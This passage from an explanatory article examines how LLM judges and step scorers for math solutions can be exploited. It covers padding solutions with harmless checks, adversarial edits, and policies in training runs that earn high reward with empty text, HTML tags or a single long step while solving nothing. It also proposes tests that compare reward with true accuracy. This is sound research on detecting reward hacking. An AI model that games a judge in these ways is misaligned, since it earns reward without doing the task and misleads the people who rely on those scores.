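Suppose a correct solution to Mia's problem has five steps with an average score of 0.8. Changing the answer to 24 dollars lowers the average to 0.7, but adding five harmless checks that score 0.95 each raises it to 0.825, which is higher than the correct solution's. The checks don't have to be deceptive, since padding without any argument also worked.

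Adding steps to a solution can't raise its lowest step score. When that score served as the score for the whole solution, only one edit succeeded. On harder problems from MATH-500, 19 edits succeeded under the same scoring, but none raised the score by more than 0.020.

Shihab and Afrin then trained the scorer on the edits they had found and attacked it again on other problems. The share of problems with a successful edit fell from 15% to between 4% and 7%. The largest increase fell from 0.333 to about 0.2, so some serious weaknesses remained. Edits from a random search were just as useful for this training, and random search had also filled more of the 25 categories. The archive is therefore mainly useful as a record of which kinds of attack someone has tried.

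Shihab and Afrin prove that testing and repairing a scorer in most categories doesn't guarantee that it is nearly safe, because the worst weakness may be in the one category left over. In a simulation of 576 categories with known weaknesses, they repaired 96% of the categories, and the worst remaining weakness was still 62% as severe as the worst original one.

A real guarantee needs to say how far an untested attack can be from a tested one:

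largest possible increase ≤ largest increase in the tested attacks + L × r

Here r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and L is the most that the increase can change per unit of distance. With rough values for the Qwen scorer after a hypothetical repair, the formula gives 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48. This is a weaker assurance than the attacks gave before any repair, when the largest increase was 0.294. Even 0.48 isn't a true bound, because the researchers estimated L only from the attacks they found and measured distance between categories rather than texts.

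### A short training run as a test

Attacks on finished solutions can also miss weaknesses that appear in training. Tiwari and colleagues searched for token strings that would raise the Qwen scorer's scores for flawed solutions. The search failed, and adding 100 tokens lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44. But a policy trained with the same scorer soon earned the maximum reward without solving any problems.

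A more realistic test is to train a policy on problems with known answers, but leave those answers out of the judge's input and the reward calculation. At regular intervals, a program compares the policy's answers with the correct ones. If the judge's reward and the policy's accuracy rise together, the judge has passed so far. If only the reward rises, the policy has probably found an exploit, and the wrong solutions with the highest rewards will show what it is.

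The gap between the two curves can also be used to calculate how often the judge accepts wrong solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right solutions, and during training the share of all solutions it accepts climbs to 90%, while the share that are right reaches only 45%. Right solutions then account for about 43 of the 90 percentage points. The other 47 come from the 55% of solutions that are wrong, so the judge now accepts 86% of wrong solutions.

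*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a policy was trained on grade-school problems, with a judge based on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct replacing the answer check. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy on the test problems peaked early. The policy had learned to write superfluous brackets and HTML tags. Penalizing drift from the original model prevented most of this, as did a penalty that steers training away from regions where small changes to the policy have large effects. With the second penalty, a weaker judge gave the same result as a stronger judge without it. A test of a judge should therefore use the same penalties as the planned training, because a judge that is adequate with one set of penalties may be inadequate with another.

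A test on easy problems could miss a judge's weakness, because in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited the judge only on problems they seldom solved. One run is also not enough. If an exploit appears in a third of runs and a test uses three, it will be absent from all three about 30% of the time.

The hardest choice is how long to train, because a judge can pass a test that ends before its first failure. In *ScalePRM*, the judge that gave only an overall verdict worked for about 400 training steps before it failed. Gadetsky and colleagues saw large differences between step scorers. With the scorer trained on human labels, the policy soon wrote empty or meaningless text that still earned a high reward. With their unsupervised scorer, the failure came much later, when the policy wrote a single step and stopped. They then trained another scorer on the unsupervised scorer's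 labels. The trivial answers disappeared, but the policy exploited the new scorer by putting its full solution into one long step.

Checking answers against known ones also can't show whether the judge rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. To find that out, someone who knows the subject has to read a sample of the highly rewarded solutions, as Qu and colleagues did with their proofs, and compare their own verdicts with those of the judge that supplied the reward.
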